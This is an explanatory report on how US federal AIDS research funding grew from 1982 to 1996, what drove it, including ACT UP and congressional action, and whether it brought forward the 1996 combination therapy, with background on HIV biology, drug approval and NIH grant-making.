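# The Surge in AIDS Research Funding and the Arrival of Combination Therapy in 1996

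## HIV, its treatment and the institutions that fund research

AIDS (acquired immunodeficiency syndrome) is the late stage of infection with HIV, the human immunodeficiency virus. Doctors in the United States first reported cases in June 1981, and the disease has since killed more than 40 million people worldwide, according to *Breaking into HIV-1's Epigenetic Vault*, a 2026 review of research towards a cure. The US government spent about $10.5 billion on AIDS research between 1982 and 1995, most of it after 1986. In 1996 doctors began to treat patients with three drugs at once, and an infection that had nearly always been fatal became one that people could live with for decades. Whether the research funding led to this treatment, and how much sooner it arrived as a result, depends on how the virus works, how drugs reach patients and how slowly public money turns into research.

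### The course of an untreated infection

HIV infects CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell that the immune system needs to fight other infections. The CD4 count is the number of these cells per cubic millimetre of blood. *Has the Rate of CD4 Cell Count Decline before Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy Changed* found that 606 Dutch men had a median count of 540 cells nine months after infection. Doctors diagnose AIDS when the count falls below 200, or when a patient develops one of certain "opportunistic" infections, which a healthy immune system normally holds off.

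Viral load, the quantity of HIV genetic material in a millilitre of blood plasma, follows a different curve. It peaks about 13 days after infection at roughly 5 million copies on average, according to *Under the Radar*, a 2025 review. The immune system then pushes it down, and within two or three months it settles at a level that differs from person to person. The chronic stage that follows can last from 2 to 20 years without treatment, according to *Does HIV infection increase male sexual behavior?* People often have no symptoms during this stage, but the virus keeps multiplying and the CD4 count keeps falling. People with higher viral loads become ill sooner.

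The silent period between infection and disease is usually given as ten years, the median in Skyscape's edition of Harrison's medical manual. Survival estimates are similar. *The natural history of HIV-1 and HIV-2 infections in adults in Africa*, by Jaffar, Grant and colleagues, found only one African study that had followed people from infection to death. Median survival in that study, in rural Uganda, was 9.8 years, close to the median in rich countries early in the epidemic. For people infected in their late twenties, *The Spectrum projection package*, which describes software for estimating HIV deaths, gives medians from 7.5 years in Thailand to 11.6 among South African miners. Age matters more than place, since people infected before 20 lived more than twice as long as people infected after 40.

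People with HIV have little time left once their immune system fails. *Duration from seroconversion to eligibility for antiretroviral therapy* estimated a median of 2.1 years from a CD4 count below 200 to death among 2,072 adults in poorer countries. *HIV-Infected Former Plasma Donors in Rural Central China* reported 1.6 years from AIDS to death without treatment, with 45% of patients dead within the first year. A drug that arrived one year late would therefore have come too late for a large share of the people who already had AIDS, but most recently infected people would have lived long enough to receive it.

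### How HIV multiplies and where the drugs act

HIV is a retrovirus, which means it carries its genes as RNA and has to copy them into DNA before an infected cell can use them. *The HIV Life Cycle*, a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), divides this cycle into seven steps, which can be condensed to five to explain how the early drugs work.

1. Entry. The virus attaches to the CD4 protein on the cell's surface and to a second protein, CCR5 or CXCR4. Its outer envelope then fuses with the cell membrane. No drug available in 1996 acted here.
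2. Copying. A viral enzyme, reverse transcriptase, turns the RNA into DNA. Both nucleoside analogues, such as AZT, and non-nucleoside inhibitors, such as nevirapine, block this step.
3. Integration. A second enzyme, integrase, inserts the viral DNA into the cell's own DNA. The first drug against it, raltegravir, came only in 2007.
4. Assembly. The cell's machinery builds long chains of viral protein. These gather at the cell surface with new viral RNA and bud off as an immature particle, which cannot yet infect anything.
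5. Cutting. A third enzyme, protease, cuts the chains into working parts, and the particle becomes infectious. Protease inhibitors block this step.

A nucleoside analogue works as a faulty building block. AZT closely resembles thymidine, one of the units from which cells make DNA, but lacks the chemical group to which the next unit would attach. The body's enzymes must first convert AZT into its active form. When reverse transcriptase then adds it to a growing DNA chain, the chain ends there, as *Recent Developments in HIV Antivirals* explains. Non-nucleoside inhibitors disable the same enzyme without acting as a building block.

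Treatment does not cure HIV because the virus inserts its DNA into the DNA of the cells it infects. The inserted DNA may stay inactive for several years, producing little or no new virus, according to *The HIV Life Cycle*, an older NIH fact sheet. Drugs that block the copying of viral RNA into DNA or the cutting of viral proteins protect new cells but do not remove DNA already inserted, so patients have to keep taking them.

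Combination therapy, in its 1996 form, means taking three or more drugs at once, from at least two classes. *Development of Anti-HIV Therapeutics* uses a slightly stricter definition, requiring that the drugs act on at least two steps of the HIV life cycle. The typical 1996 combination of two nucleoside analogues and a protease inhibitor met both definitions. According to *Antiretroviral Drug Discovery and Development*, from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which led NIH's AIDS work, pairs of nucleoside analogues had worked better than single drugs for many patients, but only for a limited time. Much of the argument about timing concerns the protease inhibitors because the other two drugs were largely available already.

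### How Congress pays for research

Federal agencies may spend only what Congress appropriates. An appropriation gives an agency "budget authority", which is permission to commit money. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the payments, called outlays, follow later and at varying speeds. A budget figure for AIDS research in a given year is therefore a poor guide to how much research had been finished by then. With limited exceptions, agencies must commit the money Congress has appropriated, for the purpose Congress named.

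The federal budget runs by fiscal year (FY), from 1 October to 30 September. Each fiscal year is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so FY1987 began on 1 October 1986. A typical agency handles three budgets at once, spending one, asking Congress for the next and planning the one after that (Heniff, 2003, *The Federal Fiscal Year*). According to the National Science Foundation (NSF) guide *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*, planning starts in July of the calendar year before the fiscal year opens. The President then sends a request to Congress around early February, and House and Senate subcommittees hold hearings and draft the bills.

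Doctors reported the first cases in June 1981. Under the budget calendar, the first budget agencies could have planned with AIDS in mind was for FY1983, and its money became available in October 1982, sixteen months after the report. Congress can act faster through a supplemental appropriation, which adds money mid-year for an urgent need, and an agency can sometimes find money in its existing budget.

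NIH is the largest single funder of medical research in the world, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (2025). It resembles a federation, and Smith's *The National Institutes of Health* (1998) counted 21 institutes and centres, each with its own field and appropriation. AIDS did not fit within one institute's field because it causes cancers, infections and damage to many organs. The National Cancer Institute and NIAID did most of the earliest work. NIH's *OAR History* records that NIAID was the lead institute by 1985 and that nearly every other institute later joined. The Office of AIDS Research was set up in 1988 to coordinate the institutes, but it had little authority until a 1993 law let it determine each institute's AIDS budget.

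In FY1997 about 82% of NIH money went to outside scientists, chiefly at universities and medical schools, and 11% to NIH's own laboratories. Outside scientists mostly choose their own projects and apply for grants. A panel of experts scores each application for scientific merit, an advisory council considers whether it suits the funding institute's programme, and the institute's staff make the final choice. Smith reports that NIH reviewed over 24,200 project applications that year and funded just over 30% of them. An extra appropriation therefore mostly raises the number of proposals that succeed, rather than buying a particular drug, and its effect depends on whether enough scientists have good proposals to offer.

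### How a drug reaches patients

A separate agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a company may sell a drug. The law has required proof of safety since 1938 and proof of effectiveness since 1962, when Congress responded to the deaths and birth defects that the tranquilliser thalidomide had caused in Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* describes the usual process. Basic research, often federally funded, yields an idea, which a company turns into a prototype and tests in animals. The company then asks the FDA for permission to test it in people, and the FDA has 30 days to object.

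*Phases of an investigation*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), generally divides human drug testing into three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 tests the drug in some 20 to 80 people to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against the disease and looks for common short-term harms, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 includes several hundred to several thousand people, so that doctors can weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

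FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, says phase 1 typically takes several months, phase 2 several months to two years, and phase 3 one to four years, for a total of roughly two to seven years. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% pass phase 3. At these rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing pass all three phases. The figures are recent and cover all diseases, so they give only a rough idea of the odds for a company developing an HIV drug in 1989.

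FDA staff review the company's trial data rather than running trials themselves. They judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients concerned, normally on the strength of two well-designed trials. This judgment depends on what other treatments exist. FDA's *Development & Approval Process* notes that a life-threatening disease with no other therapy can justify risks that would be unacceptable elsewhere. HIV posed a further difficulty because a trial that waited for deaths among recently infected people could take a decade. Since 1992 FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure reasonably likely to predict real benefit. For HIV the obvious candidates were the CD4 count and, later, viral load. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and FDA may withdraw the drug if those trials fail.

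### From the first reports to triple therapy

The approval years below come from *Antiviral drug discovery and development*, a 2026 review. *Translational HIV-1 research*, a history of HIV work in Amsterdam, gives the dates of the scientific discoveries and of the start of routine triple therapy in that city. POZ's *antiretroviral timeline* gives the dates of the blood tests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
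| June 1981 | Doctors report the first US cases |
| 1983 | Researchers isolate the virus |
| 1985 | FDA approves the first HIV antibody test |
| March 1987 | FDA approves AZT, the first HIV drug and a nucleoside analogue |
| 1991 | FDA approves didanosine, the second nucleoside analogue |
| 1992 | FDA approves zalcitabine, the third, and introduces accelerated approval |
| 1994 | FDA approves stavudine, the fourth |
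| 1995 | FDA approves lamivudine, the fifth, and in December saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor |
| 1996 | FDA approves ritonavir and indinavir (protease inhibitors), nevirapine (the first non-nucleoside inhibitor) and the first viral load test; triple therapy enters routine care |

The first HIV drug arrived four years after scientists isolated the virus, and the first to target a different enzyme, the protease inhibitor saquinavir, took almost nine more. All five earlier drugs attacked the same step of the virus's life cycle in the same way. Clinical trials take two to seven years, so they alone cannot account for the twelve years between the isolation of the virus and saquinavir. Laboratory work and companies' decisions took up much of the rest, and more or less public funding might have changed how long these took.

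### The question of acceleration

In which year would effective treatment have arrived with less money? "Effective treatment" here means a combination of drugs that keeps HIV suppressed durably, and that patients can get from their own doctors and not only in a trial. The real date is secure to within a few months: saquinavir went on sale in December 1995, and Dutch clinics introduced triple therapy on a large scale from June 1996. The uncertainty lies almost wholly in the other date, the one that nobody could observe. Acceleration is the gap between the two:

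acceleration = (year of effective treatment with less funding) − 1996

The surge in NIH spending brought combination therapy forward by three years if the treatment would otherwise have arrived in 1999, but not at all if companies would have developed it in 1996 anyway.

"Less money" also needs a definition. It could mean an AIDS budget that grew only as fast as the rest of NIH, or no AIDS budget at all, and the second comparison should show a larger effect. One also cannot assume that the rest of history would have been the same without the public money. Drug companies might have invested less without NIH's findings to build on, or more if they had seen a gap to fill. Extra money makes a drug arrive sooner only where a lack of money was causing the delay. A grant that speeds up basic virology does not help if a company's chemists are held up by a molecule that the body will not absorb.

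Whether the government spent the money well depends on more than whether it sped up treatment. Spending that brings a treatment forward can still be wasteful if half as much would have had the same effect, or if the same sum would have saved more lives if spent on another disease. Spending can also be worthwhile without speeding up treatment, for instance by showing how to prevent infections.

If AIDS activists persuaded Congress to spend more on research, they deserve part of the credit for whatever that money achieved. But they also pressed the FDA and NIH to change how those agencies tested and approved drugs, and faster trials could have brought treatment sooner without any increase in the research budget. Counting that gain as a result of funding would overstate the effect of funding.

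NIAID's *New Treatments for HIV Infection* says that the institute's collaboration with companies on protease inhibitors "helped speed product development". This claim comes from the agency that spent the money, and it includes no estimate of when the companies would have succeeded on their own.

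## How AIDS research money grew and what drove it

Federal spending on AIDS research rose from about $4 million in 1982 to $1,653 million in 1996. It roughly doubled every year up to 1988 and then slowed, growing by only 3 to 4% in 1992 and 1993. Congress had already passed two of the three steepest increases of the late 1980s when New Yorkers founded the direct-action group ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) in March 1987. The dates therefore only partly support the common account that credits the rise to activists, above all to ACT UP.

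### Three ways of counting the money

The figure of $10.5 billion for 1982 to 1995 is the sum of one column in Steckel's *Federal expenditures for HIV research, education, prevention, medical care, and cash assistance*, a table in *Historical Statistics of the United States*. That column covers research by every federal agency, and NIH's own AIDS budget is smaller. Total federal spending on AIDS is several times larger by the 1990s because it includes medical care and cash benefits. The table gives all three in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The NIH figures through 1990 come from the Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991), and later ones come from Johnson's *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs* (1998).

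| Fiscal year | Research, all agencies | NIH's AIDS budget | All federal AIDS spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 1983 | 24 | 22 | 44 |
| 1984 | 47 | 44 | 104 |
| 1985 | 84 | 64 | 205 |
| 1986 | 193 | 135 | 507 |
| 1987 | 344 | 261 | 926 |
| 1988 | 659 | 473 | 1,591 |
| 1989 | 937 | 602 | 2,297 |
| 1990 | 1,142 | 741 | 3,064 |
| 1991 | 1,275 | 807 | 3,806 |
| 1992 | 1,311 | 1,047 | 4,498 |
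| 1993 | 1,361 | 1,071 | 5,328 |
| 1994 | 1,561 | 1,296 | 6,329 |
| 1995 | 1,589 | 1,334 | 6,821 |
| 1996 | 1,653 | 1,411 | 7,522 |

NIH's AIDS budget appears to jump by 30% in 1992, but AIDS research funding across all agencies grew by only 3% that year. The figures differ because the government abolished its alcohol, drug abuse and mental health agency, which had an AIDS budget of $237 million in 1991, and moved most of that work into NIH. The all-agency column is therefore safer for measuring growth over the whole period. NIH's figures are better for the 1980s because they can be compared with the White House's request for each year.

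Comparing AIDS budget figures that cover different kinds of spending leads to odd conclusions. In the spring of 1987, the AIDS researcher Paul Naylor called for tripling the research budget, which Pendlebury, in *AIDS In The USA*, put at close to half a billion dollars. Writing about a year later, Pendlebury thought the goal might soon be met because the President had requested $2.2 billion for FY1989. But the half billion was the health agencies' entire AIDS budget, including public education, and the comparable request for FY1989 was $1.3 billion. The $2.2 billion must have included patient care. Research spending alone did not triple until FY1990.

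### Borrowed money, 1981 to 1985

AIDS appeared when NIH's budget was falling behind inflation. In real terms, the budget fell 5.6% in 1981 and a further 6.1% in 1982, and it regained its 1980 level only in 1984. For the first two years, the health agencies paid for AIDS work by taking money from other research. NIH spent $3.4 million on the disease in FY1982, about 0.1% of its budget. The National Cancer Institute co-sponsored a national conference on AIDS in September 1981 but did not invite research proposals until almost a year later.

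Congress first set aside money for AIDS in December 1982, when it gave $2 million to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which tracks outbreaks. NIH first received such money through a supplemental appropriation that President Reagan signed on 30 July 1983. The appropriation included $12.6 million for AIDS. About $9 million of that went to NIH, which was about 40% of what NIH spent on the disease that year.

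From then on, the White House asked for too little and Congress added to it. *Federal Funding for AIDS Research and Education* (Smith and Sverdloff, 1988) records each request. The next table compares the first request for NIH's AIDS work with what NIH eventually spent, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | First request | NIH spending | Spending ÷ request | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
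| 1984 | 12.5 | 44.1 | 3.5 | 104% |
| 1985 | 40.3 | 63.7 | 1.6 | 45% |
| 1986 | 60.3 | 134.7 | 2.2 | 111% |
| 1987 | 143.0 | 260.9 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 1988 | 343.9 | 473.3 | 1.4 | 81% |
| 1989 | 587.6 | 602.3 | 1.0 | 27% |

The administration's first request for FY1986 was lower than the amount Congress had already given NIH for FY1985. When the administration did raise its requests, it proposed cuts elsewhere in the budget. In August 1983 it proposed taking $22.2 million from a programme that sent doctors to underserved areas and from loans for rural development. In August 1986 it proposed an extra $138 million for AIDS along with $320 million of cuts, including $83 million from NIH and $228 million from help with poor households' heating bills.

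Members of Congress representing the worst-hit cities did much of the early pushing for AIDS research money. Henry Waxman of Los Angeles and Ted Weiss of Manhattan chaired the two House subcommittees that requested *Review of the Public Health Service's Response to AIDS* (1985), a critical assessment of the health agencies by Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment. In *Congress Asks Watchdog Agency to Report on NIH's Allocation*, Gonsalves later credited Congress with leading in the early years and pushing for the large increases. Gonsalves was then policy director of the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, and had good reason to credit activists instead.

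Congress faced pressure from outside groups. An appendix to the *Review of the Public Health Service's Response to AIDS* lists organisations that were already lobbying, educating the public or caring for patients by February 1985, two years before ACT UP was founded. Service groups had set up the AIDS Action Council in 1984 to represent them in Washington. But most gay organisations concentrated on helping the sick. In Michigan Public's *How To Demand A Medical Breakthrough*, the lawyer David Barr recalls having no time to shout at politicians, because people needed nursing and legal help to fight eviction.

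### A film star, a forecast and two reports

The large increases began with FY1986. On 19 July 1985 the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, asked Congress to let NIH spend $70.7 million on AIDS in the coming year, up from $60.3 million. Six days later a spokeswoman for the film star Rock Hudson confirmed that he had the disease, and newspapers and television covered AIDS more than they ever had. On 2 October, the day Hudson died, the House passed a bill that gave NIH $140.7 million, twice what Heckler had asked for.

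That sequence fits the view that Hudson's illness changed the politics, but it cannot prove it. Cases were also multiplying, and Congress had more than tripled the first request for FY1984 without a celebrity case to prompt it. The administration's own increase also came before the news of Hudson's illness. A deficit-reduction law then cut every AIDS programme by 4.3%. The White House proposed to withdraw more, but the appropriations subcommittees refused.

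Forecasts probably mattered more in 1986. In June the US Public Health Service projected 270,000 cumulative AIDS cases by the end of 1991. Two months later the administration raised its overall AIDS request for FY1987 from $213 million to $351 million. The Senate added $47 million for NIAID to test treatments, and on 2 October negotiators from both chambers settled on $247.9 million for NIH.

In a blunt report on AIDS published on 22 October 1986, Surgeon General C. Everett Koop explained how people caught the virus and called for sex education in schools. The report came out almost three weeks after negotiators had agreed the FY1987 figures, so it could only have affected later budgets, though it is often named among the causes of the surge. A week after Koop's report, a committee of the Institute of Medicine and the National Academy of Sciences released its own, which was also too late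 to affect the FY1987 figures. The committee called for $1 billion a year for research by 1990, and actual research spending that year was $1,142 million.

The case for more money rested more on future deaths than on current ones. *How Has Federal Research on HIV Disease Contributed to Other Fields?*, a 1990 study for Congress, summarised supporters' arguments that perhaps a million Americans were infected and likely to die, and that AIDS struck mainly adults between 25 and 45. The Institute of Medicine used a measure that reflects the age of those who died, the years of life lost before 65. AIDS cost 432,000 such years in 1987, against 1.8 million for cancer and 1.5 million for heart disease. Forecasters expected AIDS to cost between 1.2 and 1.4 million in 1991, roughly triple the 1987 figure. Research spending rose 3.7-fold over the same four years. If the government had only matched its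 budget to the forecasts, spending would have grown by a similar amount even without protests.

### ACT UP and the test of timing

ACT UP formed in New York in early 1987, when the frustration that Barr describes turned into demonstrations. The first was on Wall Street. At a second protest there, police arrested more than a hundred people, many of whom had never considered breaking the law before. Chapters soon formed across the country. Members blocked traffic, occupied offices, and studied drug research closely enough to argue with the officials who ran it.

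NIH's AIDS budget grew by 111% in FY1986, 94% in FY1987 and 81% in FY1988. ACT UP cannot have influenced the first increase. It can have had almost no influence on the second, because negotiators had agreed on $247.9 million in October 1986, which was 95% of what NIH spent in FY1987. Congress did pass a supplemental appropriation in July 1987, but that money paid for public education, testing, AZT for poor patients and faster FDA reviews.

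NIH's AIDS budget rose by $212 million in FY1988. The President's first request, which was ready before March 1987, already included $83 million of that increase. The administration added $79 million on 30 June 1987, and Congress supplied most of the rest in December. By then ACT UP had been protesting for months, so it may have helped bring about the later additions. But Congress had been enlarging the administration's requests since FY1984, and the proportion it added in FY1988 was the smallest yet. If street protest had given Congress a new reason to spend, that proportion would probably have risen.

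Percentage growth makes the early increases look large, though, because a small budget can double on very little money. Research spending across all agencies rose by $151 million in FY1987, $315 million in FY1988, $278 million in FY1989 and $205 million in FY1990. The last three increases make up almost half of the growth between 1982 and 1996. They came after ACT UP was founded and coincided with its most active period.

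The years after 1990 are harder to reconcile with a strong effect from protest. ACT UP protested at the NIH campus in May 1990. That October, Congress gave NIH $346 million more than the administration had requested for FY1991, but NIH planned to spend only about $4 million of the extra on AIDS. NIH's other research grew slightly faster than AIDS research that year, for the first time since the epidemic began. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought the field could use up to 25% more immediately, but the increase was 8.7%. Appropriators had come to feel that AIDS was taking too large a share, and from FY1990 they stopped setting a separate amount for it.

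Growth then fell to 3% in FY1992 and 4% in FY1993. Prices in biomedical research had been rising by nearly 6% a year, and if that continued, the government was paying for less AIDS research each year. Activists were still interested, but many of their campaigns were about how researchers tested drugs and who could get them, which did not depend on the size of NIH's budget. Barr thought that by the end of 1989 activists had yet to persuade politicians to put the government's full resources behind a cure. He thought that would take a movement of hundreds of thousands of people, and ACT UP had thousands.

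NIH's AIDS budget rose again in FY1994, by 21%. This was the first budget Bill Clinton proposed after becoming President in January 1993. Activists can reasonably claim some credit for the increase, since they had pressed Clinton on AIDS during the 1992 campaign, once in a shouting match at a fundraiser. But a change of government might have brought the money anyway. Johnson's figures also show that almost as much new money went to patient services as to NIH, and research spending grew by only 2% the following year.

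### What studies of disease lobbying have found

Two quantitative studies have examined whether patient groups can influence NIH funding in general. One, by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best, followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. According to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012), Best combined data on research spending by NIH and the Defense Department with data on deaths, the tax records of disease charities and lists of advocates who testified to Congress. Diseases with strong organisations received millions of dollars more than others. Each extra $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more in research funding for that disease the following year, according to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*

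Lobbying budgets were tiny next to research budgets, so even a return as large as 25 to 1 does not show what share of the money lobbying explains. The data are also observational, and a disease that is killing more people, or that scientists have just begun to understand, attracts both lobbyists and grants. Finally, the data begin in 1989, when AIDS research already received $937 million a year, so they cannot be used to test what caused the surge.

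Best also found that diseases people tend to blame on the patient did badly in research funding, which makes AIDS look like an exception. The Society Pages, a sociology site, gives lung and liver cancer as examples, since many people link them to smoking and drinking. AIDS carried at least as much stigma in the 1980s, yet it came to receive more research money than any other disease. Exceptional organisation may have overcome the stigma. Another possible reason is that AIDS, unlike lung cancer, was infectious and still spreading, which frightened even people who had little sympathy for those who already had it.

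In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2014), Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat examined how lobbying might affect NIH funding for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. Groups that lobbied more tended to obtain "soft earmarks", passages in the reports attached to spending bills that urge NIH to study a particular disease. NIH then appeared to respond by inviting proposals on that disease. Ordinary grants, which make up more than two-thirds of the total, showed no such link. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect at 3 to 15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

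Lobbying also worked better for diseases where science was advancing or deaths were rising. Hegde and Sampat suggest that lobbying may serve partly to inform politicians, in which case it would not necessarily distort research. In the late 1980s, AIDS science was advancing and deaths were rising, so AIDS advocates probably did better than the average patient group. We can't tell how much better from Hegde and Sampat's study, because it covered rare diseases a decade later.

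Many rival groups thought AIDS research was growing at the expense of other diseases. POZ's *The Attack of the Killer Causes* describes the chart they showed Congress, which compared deaths and research funding for their own disease with those for AIDS. "Dollars per death" became a standard complaint, and both houses held hearings in 1997 on how NIH set its priorities. Best (2019), in *Budget Battles*, found that disease lobbying rarely became a zero-sum contest and that campaigns succeeded most when NIH's whole budget was growing. Richard Klausner, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, similarly argues in CancerNetwork's *Cancer Advocates Actively Influence Biomedical Funding* that advocates mainly increase total funding.

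After interviews at NIH and in Congress, the Institute of Medicine found little reason to think that AIDS money in the 1980s would otherwise have gone to other research, because Congress treated it as a separate budget until FY1989. AIDS accounted for 18.5% of NIH's budget growth between 1981 and 1990, and the rest of the agency's budget also grew.

### How much of the growth activism can claim

Annual AIDS research spending rose by $1,649 million between 1982 and 1996. About $340 million of that increase, or 21%, had come by FY1987, and ACT UP was responsible for essentially none of it. The remaining 79% is the most that could be credited to the group, and crediting it with all of that would ignore the effects of the epidemic, the forecasts, the scientists and the members of Congress who were already voting for more.

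Two rough calculations put the activists' share of the growth between 13% and 40%. If activists raised AIDS research spending by 15%, the top of Hegde and Sampat's range, they would account for about $215 million of the 1996 budget, or 13% of the growth. If Congress would otherwise have stopped at the roughly $1 billion that scientists were already requesting by early 1987, and activists won everything above that, they would account for about $650 million, or 40%.

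It therefore seems plausible that ACT UP and the groups that came out of it account for between an eighth and two-fifths of the growth, though neither figure is a measurement. The low figure is based on the assumption that an unusually forceful movement had the same effect as an ordinary patient lobby. The high one includes several years of inflation, but it is also based on the assumption that Congress would have followed scientific advice without public pressure. Activists may also have prevented cuts after 1990, when rival groups were attacking the AIDS budget, which spending tables would not show. Adding the quieter lobbying of 1983 to 1986 would raise the share, but nobody has managed to separate its effect from that of sympathetic members of Congress.

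Any research funding that ACT UP added came in budgets from FY1988 onwards. The first of that money became available in late 1987, so it had little more than eight years to affect the treatments that reached patients in 1996.

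## How NIH turned money into research

NIH's AIDS budget grew more than sevenfold between FY1985 and FY1988, but the number of scientists who knew how to study HIV could not grow that fast. A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money it can turn into good work in a given time. Money above that limit still gets spent, but it goes to weaker projects or to programmes that nobody has time to run properly. Spending on training and laboratories raises the limit, but only over years. If AIDS research was near its limit in the late 1980s, the surge probably sped up the development of treatments by less than its size suggests.

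### From appropriation to laboratory

NIH's AIDS funding went first to its institutes. In FY1990, NIAID received 53 percent and the National Cancer Institute 20 percent. Each institute could then spend its share in several ways.

- In its own laboratories. These could start at once, because NIH already employed the scientists.
- By contract. NIH decides what work it wants and pays an outside organisation to do it.
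- By an ordinary investigator's grant. The scientist chooses the question and NIH waits for the application.
- By a solicited grant. NIH announces a topic and a sum of money, and scientists apply for a share.
- By cooperative agreement. This is a large grant, usually solicited, in which NIH staff help to direct the work.

Reviewers scored grant applications from 100, the best, to 500, and each institute funded applications down to a cutoff that depended on its budget. According to the Institute of Medicine's 1991 review, the fullest account of how NIH handled the surge, a grant usually took nine months from application to award. GAO's *AIDS Research*, a report by Congress's auditors on awards made in FY1986, put the average at 10 to 11 months.

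Slow review matters little in an established field, where reviewed applications are always waiting for money, but AIDS had no such queue. Congress added money to the FY1988 budget in December 1987, and NIH normally had to commit a year's money by the end of the fiscal year, in this case 30 September 1988. If NIH had invited proposals in January and allowed two months for writing them, a nine-month review would have ended in December, too late to use the money, while a six-month review would have ended in September, just in time. In 1988 Congress required NIH to review AIDS applications within six months, starting with those due that February and March.

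### Contracts before grants

NIH usually waited for good proposals, but this was too slow for AIDS, so it relied at first on its own laboratories and then on contracts. The Institute of Medicine gives the percentage of NIH's AIDS budget that went through each channel.

| Channel | 1982 | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 | 1990 | Non-AIDS research, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH's own laboratories | 47 | 27 | 20 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
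| Contracts | 13 | 35 | 53 | 29 | 27 | 6 |
| Project grants | 20 | 33 | 19 | 41 | 39 | 60 |

In FY1986, when its AIDS budget more than doubled, NIH spent 53% of that budget on contracts and 19% on project grants. It spent 5% of the rest of its budget on contracts and 56% on project grants. Much of the AIDS contract money went to set up large programmes, especially the centres that would test drugs in patients.

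Part of the recovery in project grants after 1986 came from reclassification. In 1987 NIH converted its contracts with the trial centres into cooperative agreements, which it counts as project grants, although the centres went on doing the same work. The number of ordinary investigators' grants is a better measure, and it rose from 111 in FY1986 to 307 in FY1988. At NIAID, unsolicited applications rose from 150 to more than 400 between FY1987 and FY1988, while solicited ones fell from 250 to 130. By then, about two years after the big funding increases began, large numbers of scientists were proposing their own ideas for AIDS research.

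### The quality of the grants

NIH funded some weak work early on. Of the 30 AIDS grants that the National Cancer Institute made in 1983, 17 scored worse than 200, though the institute's cutoff for other research was 181. NIH spent under $22 million on AIDS that year, so the sums were small. By 1985, 25 of the 27 AIDS grants from the cancer institute and NIAID had scores of 180 or better.

Grant scores alone cannot show how well NIH spent its AIDS money in FY1986 and FY1987, because about half of it went through contracts, which the published comparison leaves out. According to the Institute of Medicine, the scores of AIDS and non-AIDS grants converged in FY1988. In FY1989 the median score for funded investigators' grants was 160 for AIDS and 153 for other subjects, a small difference.

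The two scores may not be fully comparable. NIH had set up special AIDS panels to handle the applications, three in 1988 and seven by 1990. Their members compared AIDS proposals mainly with one another, so they could have graded generously without realizing it. Scores also reflect what reviewers expect from a project rather than its results.

Money soon became scarce again. In FY1989 NIH funded 34% of approved AIDS applications, compared with 27% of other approved applications. By FY1991 it expected to fund about 25% of both, although reviewers rated about 37% of AIDS applications excellent or outstanding. The committee's view that the field could immediately use up to 25% more money is therefore plausible for investigators' grants, but much less so for the clinical trials.

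### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Good proposals were scarce at first because most of the people who could have written them were working on other topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. Because scientists can ignore a targeted call for proposals, their decisions to apply indicate how large an incentive they need to switch. The model also accounts for competition, since each applicant's chances depend on who else applies.

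According to the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, still a fairly small difference in topic, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. At that cost, the $212 million increase in NIH's AIDS budget in FY1988 would have moved about 200 scientists that far. Adjusting for inflation would raise the number, perhaps to several hundred.

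These estimates probably overstate the cost for AIDS. Some retrovirologists hardly had to change subject, and a frightening new epidemic gave scientists reasons to switch that an ordinary call for proposals does not. The estimates also describe NIH in general, not AIDS research in particular. Still, they help explain why NIH could double its AIDS spending in a year without doubling the number of good laboratories working on HIV.

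Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may outweigh the extra cost. The early AIDS scores suggest the opposite. This may be because a call for proposals works best when able people in neighbouring fields are ready to answer it, and in 1982 few scientists knew enough about AIDS to write a convincing plan.

### The AIDS Clinical Trials Group

The largest program NIH built with the new money was the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), NIAID's national network for testing treatments. It grew to 47 centres in less than four years. By June 1990 it had nearly 90 trials under way and planned to start 33 more that year. According to the Institute of Medicine, four medical officers were responsible for all of them.

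The network's leaders wanted it to work like a non-profit drug company, taking every possible AIDS drug through every phase of testing. Congress and the public were pressing for new drugs, and it was hard to refuse a trial. The committee concluded that the network could not do high-quality work on so many drugs, and advised it to concentrate on trials that companies were unlikely to run, such as those that combined drugs or compared rival companies' products.

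A proposed trial had to pass through a study group, two more ACTG committees and NIAID's AIDS division before a team could start on the detailed plan. More committees then revised the plan, and each hospital's ethics board had to approve it. Investigators often added tests that interested them during this process, and every centre then had to perform those tests. NIH's own clinical scientists, who worked at one site and wrote their own plans, could go from an idea to the first patient in two to four months. The comparison favours them because most of their trials were small phase 1 studies, but the committee still found the ACTG's procedure too inefficient.

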